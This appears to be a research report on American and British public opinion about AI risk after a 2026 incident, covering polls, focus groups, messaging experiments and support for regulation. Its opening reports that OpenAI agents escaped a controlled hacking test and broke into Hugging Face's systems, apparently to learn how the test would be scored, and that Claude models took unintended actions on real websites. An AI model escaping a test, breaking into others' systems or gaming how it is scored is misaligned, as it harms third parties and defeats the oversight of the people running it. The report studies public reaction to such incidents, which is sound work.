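OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the controlled test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

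By 16 October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A week earlier, Anthropic had reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, though it called the impact minimal.

These incidents differed from the nuclear accidents in ways that should weaken their effect on the public. No town had to evacuate, and there was little for television to show. The news also came out over several months, so there was no single day when most people learned that something had gone wrong. But a long series of disclosures can keep a subject in the news after the first story would have faded.

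### Polls from before and after

The clearest rise came in the Existential Risk Observatory's open-ended question about causes of human extinction, where mentions of AI rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% in August 2026. The organisation suggests that faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" of heavy media coverage may both have contributed. It also thinks awareness may be growing about as fast as it did after the launch of ChatGPT. Mentions rose by about 1.25 points a month in both periods, which supports this, but each rate is based on only two small surveys.

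Awareness was already rising before the summer. Between April 2024 and December 2025, the share grew by about 0.45 points a month. At that rate it would have reached nearly 28% by August 2026 without any new incident, which accounts for about 4 of the 10 points. With 300 people per survey, the other 6 could well be chance.

Quinnipiac's polls show no such rise. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September it was 53%, and the share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. The big increase came earlier, from 44% expecting more harm in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same eleven months, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

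Both results can be right. A break-in at a software company gives people a reason to think AI could escape control, but little reason to expect it to spoil their daily lives. Quinnipiac's question about threats to human survival would allow a better comparison, but its March poll asked only how concerned people were about AI in general. The 80% who were concerned in March and the 73% who were concerned about survival in September answered different questions, so the lower figure doesn't mean people had calmed down.

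Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans every few weeks about AI's effect on society. In September, 39% called it negative, up from 36% in August and the highest since they began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance. Both polls also took place after the break-in, so they provide little evidence of people's first reaction to it.

Other surveys confirm that Americans had soured on AI before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have caused that change. Gallup (2026), which finished interviewing on 11 May, reported that they had "cooled toward the technology" after two years of improving attitudes. The change was especially strong among the young. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good. According to Roser, Pew's survey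 in late June found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021.

### Why the polls can't isolate the effect

Even a large change between two polls wouldn't show that the break-in caused it, because people polled in late September could have been reacting to other events. In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned and, according to Landymore, accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Candidates were also campaigning for the midterm elections, and communities were arguing over new data centres.

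The warnings may have reached more people than the break-in did. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its results as a response to "a series of warnings" that week. But the events are hard to separate, because some of the warnings might have attracted little attention if the break-in hadn't made them seem more credible.

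An incident may also change opinion by too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Quinnipiac's March survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September survey was equally precise, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.7 points. If only a third of Americans had heard of the break-in, it would have to raise the share of them expecting more harm by 14 points for the national change to exceed that margin.

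Pollsters could narrow down the possible causes by asking the same question often. YouGov (2026) asked about AI in a poll on 25 to 27 July, and YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in another poll on 18 to 21 September. Asking identical questions every week between those dates would show whether opinion moved after the first reports, after the resignation, or steadily throughout. Researchers can sometimes get better evidence when a big story breaks during a survey, by comparing people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after, as long as the two groups are otherwise similar.

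The most direct method is a survey experiment. Researchers could describe the break-in to a random half of the people who hadn't heard of it and compare their answers with the other half's. This would measure the effect of learning about the incident, but not the effect of weeks of coverage and conversation.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident in focus groups

The closest evidence of how people react to learning about the break-in comes from focus groups run by Engagious, an American consultancy. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, one on 28 and 29 July and the other on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. The message in these tests was a case for safety rules that moved from AI's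 present problems to possible future catastrophes.

In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The full extent of the break-in became known between the rounds, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened. Most participants had not heard of the break-in before they arrived, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

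That last detail helps explain why the national polls moved so little. If most Americans were as unaware of the break-in as these participants in mid-August, it could have strongly affected those who learned about it and had almost no effect on the country as a whole. The Observatory's online respondents may have been more likely to see the news.

It is less clear why the executives' warnings failed to persuade conservatives. In the September Politico poll that Landymore describes, only 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. People may believe an executive is sincere and still regard his warning as speculation. With the account of the break-in, they didn't have to trust anyone's forecast, because they could judge for themselves what an escape in a test implied.

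It also seems to have reminded participants of fiction. In the second round, participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. But the second script may have prompted these comparisons by acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction.

The comparison between the rounds has other weaknesses. Engagious replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with the more popular claim that it is "dehumanizing", which could have made participants more receptive to everything that followed. Participants also heard the message later in a summer of bad news about AI, which could have affected even those who had missed the break-in. No control group heard the old script in August, so the effects of the new account, the other edits and the later date are impossible to separate.

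Focus groups are small and don't represent the country, and people in a room can influence one another. Engagious published a summary without the number of participants or their dial scores, so readers can't check the size of the effect. It was also looking for a message that would build support for regulation, which might have made it more inclined to see success. The result is still useful because it suggests that an incident can persuade people who discount expert warnings, and a survey experiment could test this cheaply. The evidence doesn't show whether participants still felt the same way a month later.

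A further test could use Dillon and Tinsley's distinction. One group would read that the agents escaped and might have done much worse, and another that they escaped but the companies contained the damage. If people who read the second account felt safer than people who read neither, publicity about AI incidents could reduce concern as well as raise it.

### Had attention faded by November?

The subject was still in the news on November 16, when California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Lawsuits and official inquiries can revive attention to an incident long after the first reports, so it needn't decline smoothly.

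News coverage doesn't show what the public thought, though, and the polls end too early to show it either. Roser published his comparison of five surveys on the same day as the lawsuit, but the latest survey had ended on 13 October. That survey, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), found that most Americans thought AI was bad for society. According to Roser, 17% called it "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". Opinion was therefore negative three months after the break-in, as it had been before.

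Under Downs's cycle, fear of losing control of AI would fade, but some of the new rules and institutions would survive. British opinion on nuclear power took about nine months to recover after Fukushima. If alarm about AI fades at a similar pace and no new incident interrupts the decline, polls in spring 2027 should show it. The best polls for comparison would repeat Quinnipiac's question about human survival and the questions about extinction and political priorities that The Argument asked just before the break-in.

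## Which communication methods from climate, nuclear and health risks work for AI?

Warnings about catastrophic AI risk can change some beliefs within an hour. But researchers haven't shown that any method from climate, nuclear or health communication leads people to give the danger higher priority weeks later. Several of these methods were also less effective in their original fields than campaigners tend to assume. Consensus messaging, which climate researchers have tested heavily, relies on agreement among experts, but AI experts disagree. Warnings about extinction don't seem to make people care less about the harm AI is already doing.

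### Telling people what experts agree on

Most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. Consensus messaging tries to correct this by telling them that 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are changing the climate. According to the gateway belief model, the theory behind the method, people who learn this raise their estimate of the agreement. They then become more likely to believe in climate change and worry about it, which makes them more willing to support public action.

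In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,104 Americans in which raising people's estimate of the scientific consensus also raised their belief in climate change. *The gateway belief model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans, supported this finding.

The chain from perceived scientific consensus to worry to support for public action looks weaker in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Its 10,527 participants estimated on average that 85% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, 12 percentage points too low. About a third of them then read a message giving the correct figure of 97%, and another third read a control text. The message raised estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, so a randomly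 chosen reader of the message would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen reader of the control text about 63% of the time. The effect on worry was 0.05 standard deviations, which lowers that probability to 51%. The effect on support for public action was 0.02 standard deviations, and the data slightly favoured no effect.

*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and did find an increase in support for public action. This result can be reconciled with that of the 27-country test because the meta-analysis followed the effect through each step of the model. If the message raises perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived consensus adds 0.15 of worry, and each standard deviation of worry adds 0.4 of support, then the effect on support is the product of the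 three, about 0.03. To detect an effect that small by comparing two groups, researchers would need about 20,000 people in each, and the 27-country test had about 3,500. The step-by-step method can detect it, but only by assuming that nothing else, such as a general trust in science, makes people both see a consensus and want action.

Part of the large first effect might also come from people repeating the "97%" they have just read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, however, argues that the messages do correct people's beliefs about the consensus. Either way, people can learn what scientists think and stay about as worried as before.

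Consensus messaging has been tested on AI, but not on its dangers. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness only indirectly, by making people think that scientists agreed, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. This suggests that the first step of the model works for AI when there is a consensus to report.

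It's hard to say what the message would be for catastrophic AI risk. A campaigner could truthfully report that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. But the median American in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll said about 15%, so the researchers' estimate might well reassure people. An opponent could also truthfully reply that only 3.4% of the answers in the survey Karanam describes mentioned existential risk.

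Experts come closer to agreeing that the danger deserves attention. In Field's survey, more than three-quarters of people with machine-learning experience said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That much agreement may still not be enough to persuade the public. In the 27-country test, a second message added that 88% of surveyed authors of United Nations climate reports consider climate change a crisis, but it persuaded people no better than the 97% figure alone. The 88% figure may leave too much visible dissent, or people may have had little to learn from it because they had already guessed it almost correctly.

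If either explanation is right, telling people that experts agree about AI risk may have little effect. In 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the statement. Learning that most experts agree too would confirm those voters' view, but it might not change anything.

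The effect of a message that quoted only the worried experts would also be easy to undo. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes studies in which people's estimates of the consensus fell after they read material from sceptical organisations, or news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space. Such coverage is misleading on climate, but a news report that gave both camps of AI experts equal space might be fair.

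*Learning from and about scientists* (2024) suggests that people also learn something about scientists from a consensus message. If part of the effect depends on trusting the experts, it may be weaker for AI, because many AI experts work for companies whose leaders most Americans distrust. Consensus messaging about catastrophic AI risk is untested, and there are good reasons to expect it to have little effect.

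### Fear, with and without something to do

Health campaigns have used fear for decades, for example in photographs of diseased lungs and warnings about measles. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American pupils lectures on dental hygiene that varied in how frightening they were. The mildest lecture changed the pupils' reported habits most, and the most frightening changed them least. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach thought frightened people might stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget and play down what they had heard.

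Later theories held that the result depends on efficacy, meaning whether people think they can help reduce the danger. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains the best known of them, the extended parallel process model. If people who feel threatened see an effective response, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If they see none, they try to control their fear instead, and the easiest way is to avoid the subject or decide that the threat is exaggerated.

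Researchers still disagree about how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back more than half a century and notes that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* is sceptical, citing a meta-analysis in which fear changed behaviour only when people perceived both a threat and a way to deal with it. But a 2015 meta-analysis of 248 samples by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had a modest positive effect on average. The effect was larger when the message mentioned an effective response, but fear also helped without one.

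Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes, since attitudes and intentions are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

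*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing a pure fear appeal about AI. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change anyone's views in a single session, the researchers gave one group a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. One passage compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

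The 97 Americans in this group viewed AI's effect on society less favorably after reading the packet. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had changed their views than if it hadn't. They also became less confident that testing can make AI systems safe, though the evidence for this was weaker (about 37 to 1). It was unclear whether they became more worried about humans losing control, so this result doesn't show that a frightening text conveys that danger.

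Hou and colleagues only compared the same group before and after. They also asked different questions about testing each time, which may account for some of that change. The result on society avoids this problem because it uses a single question about AI's overall effect.

The loss of confidence in testing should worry campaigners. Testing is one of the main things companies and governments can do about the danger, so a text that makes it look useless may raise fear while weakening readers' belief that the danger can be reduced. According to the extended parallel process model, this combination is the most likely to make people avoid the subject.

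Hou and colleagues didn't vary efficacy, and neither did Field, Ward, or Menon and Zhang in their experiments with other AI texts. The experiments on socially good AI come closest. In those, hope played a larger part when people thought scientists could work together well, but the messages offered a benefit instead of a threat. None of these studies therefore tests the central claim of the health research, that fear works best alongside an effective response, for catastrophic AI risk.

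Even a well-supported health result might not apply to AI. A vaccine protects the person who gets it whether or not her neighbours get it too, but a letter to a member of Congress about AI achieves almost nothing unless many other people also write, and the law they are asking for might not work. Campaigners would have to convince people that enough others will write and that the law could work before the frightening part of the message could be useful.

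### Does one worry crowd out another?

The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one danger leaves them less worried about others. Her evidence included farmers in Argentina whose concern about the climate fell as they became more concerned about politics. Critics of AI extinction warnings similarly fear that these warnings will distract people from biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs.

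The Covid-19 pandemic tested whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. In a 2023 paper, Matthew Sisco and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about worry, but found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, which suggests that people's attention is more limited than their capacity for worry.

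*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea on AI in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants were mostly American, though half of the second sample was British. They read five headlines with opening lines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic.

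Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this wording mixed up likelihood and impact, and in the later experiments they asked about each separately.

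Reading about existential risk didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about it rated AI as *more* capable of causing immediate harm. The critics' best evidence comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those tests would be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

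The third experiment deserves the most weight because it was larger, with 4,800 people, and had everyone rate every harm, whereas earlier participants had rated only one harm of each kind. The perceived impact of immediate harms rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as critics describe should have shown up.

However, participants in these experiments did not have to choose between dangers. Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time, so extinction could still displace deepfakes in news coverage and parliamentary debate, even if readers worry about both. Present evidence counts against a finite pool of worry for AI, but a finite pool of attention remains quite plausible.

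Campaigners who prefer to talk about jobs also need to know whether warnings about present harms make people less concerned about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi set out to test only whether warnings about catastrophe distract people from present harms. But their data are public and include a group that read only about immediate risks, so someone could check the opposite effect fairly easily.

### Leading with jobs and children

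Climate campaigners have long hoped to win people over by talking about more immediate concerns, such as health. In 2012, Teresa Myers and colleagues found that Americans who read about climate change as a health problem felt more hopeful than those who read about it as an environmental or security problem. But in 2016, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found that stressing benefits to health, the economy or communities didn't raise support for climate policy. People may like a message better without becoming more willing to act on it.

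Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would do most to get them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

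Trippenbach and colleagues used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. On average, a message appeared about three times per person and about 3,500 times in the whole survey. The two picks in each round rank five of the six possible pairs, because the most compelling message ranks above the other three and the least compelling ranks below the remaining two.

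The method prevents people from calling every message "very compelling", as they might on an ordinary rating scale, but it measures only relative appeal. Every set produces one winner and one loser, so some theme must rank first and another last, whether all 18 messages are excellent or none would get anyone to sign anything. An extinction message that people find almost as compelling as a jobs message could lose nearly every comparison with it.

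People can also choose a message as compelling without changing their beliefs. Suppose 70 out of 100 people already think AI will destroy jobs. They may all pick the jobs message because it expresses what they think, without changing their minds. A message about extinction might irritate 60 of the 100 but convince five who had never considered it. It would rank far lower but change more beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't measure beliefs before and after, so their survey can't show which message changes minds. They also didn't check whether anyone later signed a petition.

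This is why their result doesn't conflict with that of Hoes and Gilardi, who randomly assigned headlines and found that those about existential risk did change what people thought AI could do. People in both studies also took the more familiar harms more seriously, rating them as more likely in one study and more compelling in the other. Reading about extinction can change people's beliefs about it even if it remains the issue they are least likely to sign a petition about.

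Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about tangible risks work better than messages about abstract ones, but their results for weapons of mass destruction complicate this. An AI-assisted attack with these weapons would be a catastrophe, and few Americans have experienced anything like it. Yet this theme did better than inequality, mental health and existential risk, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Perhaps people accept a catastrophic danger more easily when it involves a weapon and someone who wants to use it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that current worries about global security also helped.

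Three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say on a theme. Mental health would have scored about average without one very low-scoring message, in which a speaker describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. Better-written messages might also have raised the score for existential risk, though it ranked last or second to last in most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

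The popularity of the jobs theme may not produce much political action either. In focus groups from the same research, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure for rules on familiar harms will lead to independent audits and safety tests that also guard against catastrophe, but they admit that this pressure might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

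Americans prefer messages that lead with concrete harms, but there is no evidence yet that hearing them makes anyone take catastrophic AI risk more seriously. Campaigners could also combine concrete harms and catastrophic risk in one message, as Engagious did with a message that started with jobs, data centres and harm to children and only later mentioned catastrophe.

### An hour instead of a headline

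The argument that AI might escape human control has several steps, so it might help to give people more time with it than a headline takes to read. The political scientist James Fishkin has run "deliberative polls" on subjects including climate and energy. In these polls, a random sample of citizens discuss a subject for many hours with access to experts. Participants often change their minds, and a control group shows whether opinion was changing anyway.

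Kestin and Soares report a smaller exercise on AI, at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes, and from the audience for another 13. Beforehand and afterwards, audience members could use an anonymous survey to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

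About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. The average answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

People who had heard little about the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Nine of those 15 raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the objections. Ten people are too few to establish that, but the results fit a more general pattern in which a message has the most effect on people who haven't heard it before.

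The audience was very unlike the public. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was about 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the question assumed that companies would face little interference, which may have raised the estimate. 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. People who choose to attend a talk on extinction risk are presumably more open to the idea than those who don't.

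Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early or lost interest. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be about 4 points instead of 6. There was no control group, and people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may want to agree with him. Soares also helped write up the results, although he and Kestin list most of these problems.

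Field found that a brief excerpt barely changed the views of people with machine-learning experience, while the longer packet that Hou and colleagues used had a clear effect on some of the public's views. Length may not explain the difference, because the two studies also had very different audiences. The evidence for longer exposure is mixed. A fair test would invite a random sample, pay them to attend, and send half of them to a lecture on another topic for comparison.

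### Stories and films

About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, when ABC broadcast it in November 1983. It is doubtful that the film changed public opinion, although campaigners often cite it as proof that a vivid story can, and Trippenbach and colleagues say it influenced both opinion and policy. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans shortly before and after the broadcast, and reported in 1986 that their views had hardly moved. People may have changed their minds during the weeks of publicity beforehand, or they may already have feared nuclear war so much that the film added little to their fear.

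*The Day After* may have mattered more through its effect on Ronald Reagan than through its effect on public opinion. He saw the film at a private screening and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Whether this affected his later arms agreements with the Soviet Union is debatable, but no opinion poll would have detected it. A drama about losing control of AI could similarly influence a president without changing the polls.

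The evidence for vivid stories about one person is weaker than their reputation suggests. In a classic experiment on charity fundraising, people gave twice as much to one named hungry girl as to millions of hungry people. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated it with about 1,000 people and found no sign of the effect. An earlier meta-analysis had found a real but tiny effect, with a correlation of 0.05.

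In Ward's experiment on AI, stories about a single victim had only a slight advantage over statistics, which is closer to the meta-analysis's finding than to the classic study's. Most of the effect came from learning about the harm in either form.

Real cases may affect people more than any message written for an experiment. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The 2023 extinction statement and that year's AI safety summit in Britain had produced no comparable rise. But people search for what is in the news, and search counts don't measure what they believe or what they want done.

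In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had participants tell an AI system about their circumstances and then spend several minutes writing a story with it about their own lives after some event. In the stories for one experiment, with 1,007 people, cuts to science funding had left participants waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In those for the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites had disrupted their daily routine.

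Writing the story made both risks feel closer than reading a professionally written one did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Writing it also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.67 standard deviations compared with using the same system to write about something unrelated, but support for science funding rose by a statistically insignificant 0.10. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. People who knew little about either subject tended to respond more strongly.

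An AI catastrophe is more like the satellite attack than science funding because it is technical, unfamiliar and less partisan, so the method seems worth trying. The story would have to describe a catastrophe short of extinction, since the narrator must survive to tell it. One concern is that a personal story could probably make even an imaginary danger feel closer, whereas a consensus message at least gives people evidence about whether the danger is real.

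### The verdicts

In the table, "holds" means that experiments on AI support the method, and "fails" means that they contradict it. "Mixed" means that the evidence on AI is divided or covers only part of the claim. "Untested" means that no adequate test on catastrophic AI risk is described here.

| Method or claim | Evidence from other risks | Evidence on AI | Verdict for catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
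| Consensus messaging | Corrects estimates of agreement on climate change, with tiny effects on worry | Indirect effects on support for socially good AI | Untested |
| Fear combined with an effective response | Changes health attitudes, with much less evidence on behaviour | Hou and colleagues tested fear alone | Untested |
| One worry crowds out another | Little sign of it during Covid-19, though attention did shift | Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction | Fails |
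| Leading with concrete harms | People like such messages on climate, but support for policy doesn't rise | Trippenbach and colleagues found that people prefer them, but didn't measure beliefs | Mixed |
| Longer exposure | Deliberative polls often change minds | Kestin and Soares found a modest rise in a self-selected audience | Mixed |
| Vivid stories about one victim | The classic experiment failed to replicate | Ward found a very small advantage | Mixed |
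| Making the danger feel closer | Ashkinaze and colleagues changed policy views clearly on one subject out of two | UC Merced reported that nearer dates didn't make people significantly more alarmed about job loss | Untested, and fails for job loss |
| Correcting errors about exponential growth | Raised support for social distancing | No experiment has linked the correction to fear of catastrophe | Untested |
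| Presenting near misses as near-disasters | Made people more cautious about hurricanes and other hazards | None | Untested |
| Describing a real incident instead of quoting executives | Nuclear accidents reduced support for nuclear power, often briefly | Engagious found it persuasive in focus groups without a control group | Untested in an experiment |

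## Does public concern turn into political demand for oversight?

Most Americans want stricter oversight of AI, but few act on that wish or choose a candidate because of it. Fear of catastrophe is only one of their reasons for wanting oversight. In a 2024 experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy, over 40% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one. American voters turned against the AI industry's data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections, but largely because of local complaints such as electricity bills. Some governments have passed laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk, but these seem to have come more from experts, officials and a few legislators than from voter pressure.

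### Who supports oversight, and why

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March 2026. In it, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little".

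Support looks even broader when pollsters ask about a specific measure. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of American adults said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% disagreed. Later that month, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

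Many people who want oversight of AI don't fear for humanity's survival. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% of adults were not so concerned or not concerned at all that AI could threaten it, yet 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. At least 16% of adults, nearly two-thirds of the unconcerned, must hold both views. In the Annenberg survey, 43% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive still said the government had done too little. That group was only about 7% of the sample, or some 90 people, so the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The two views are compatible, just as people can want restaurants inspected without expecting to be poisoned.

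Which harms lead people to want oversight is less clear. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. "Human control" could mean preventing a superintelligent machine from taking over, or just having a person check an AI system's decision to refuse a loan.

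The share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete also rose by seven points in a year, to 27%, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Associated Press story in Fortune said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. A poll that recorded only his support for regulation would not show that he had two different fears and little hope of affecting either.

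### What people would give up for it

People give up nothing by supporting a rule in a poll, so support could shrink once they learn what they would lose under it. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development, and 86% still agreed, only 5 points fewer than the 91% who wanted guardrails. But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so the prospect of slower development may have made the standards more attractive to them. A harder test would mention the possible loss of something they want, such as the medical breakthroughs that 57% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to help with.

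People also differ on how much to slow AI development. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 47% said slow down and 30% said stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A politician would therefore start with majority support for safety standards but less than a third for a halt.

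The most common political argument against slowing AI development is that China would get ahead. Donald Trump has used it, and it seems to appeal to a minority. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults called promoting innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competing with China as highly important, though similar shares of both parties wanted AI kept under human control.

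Those ratings don't show how people would choose between safety and competition, because respondents could call every goal important. If 80% gave high importance to human control and 45% to competing with China, at least 25% gave it to both. A warning about China could most easily weaken support for safety standards among these people. To measure the effect, a pollster could ask a random half of the sample whether they support safety standards "even if China's AI becomes more advanced than ours", and ask the other half the same question without those words.

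### From an opinion to a signature

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on whether people who want politicians to act on AI will do something about it themselves. The experiment ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024 with 11,418 participants (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy). It covered the effects of AI and automation on work, not catastrophic risk.

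Participants knew little about the technology but had firm views on its consequences. Given three descriptions of how large language models work, only 24% of the control group correctly chose the one saying that the models make predictions, fewer than would be expected from guessing. In the same group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% said they were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. Those who wanted intervention mostly cited job losses, a need for regulation or a general dislike of AI.

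Before answering the questions about policy and petitions, everyone outside the control group read a statement by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs, and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

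The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points compared with the control group.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

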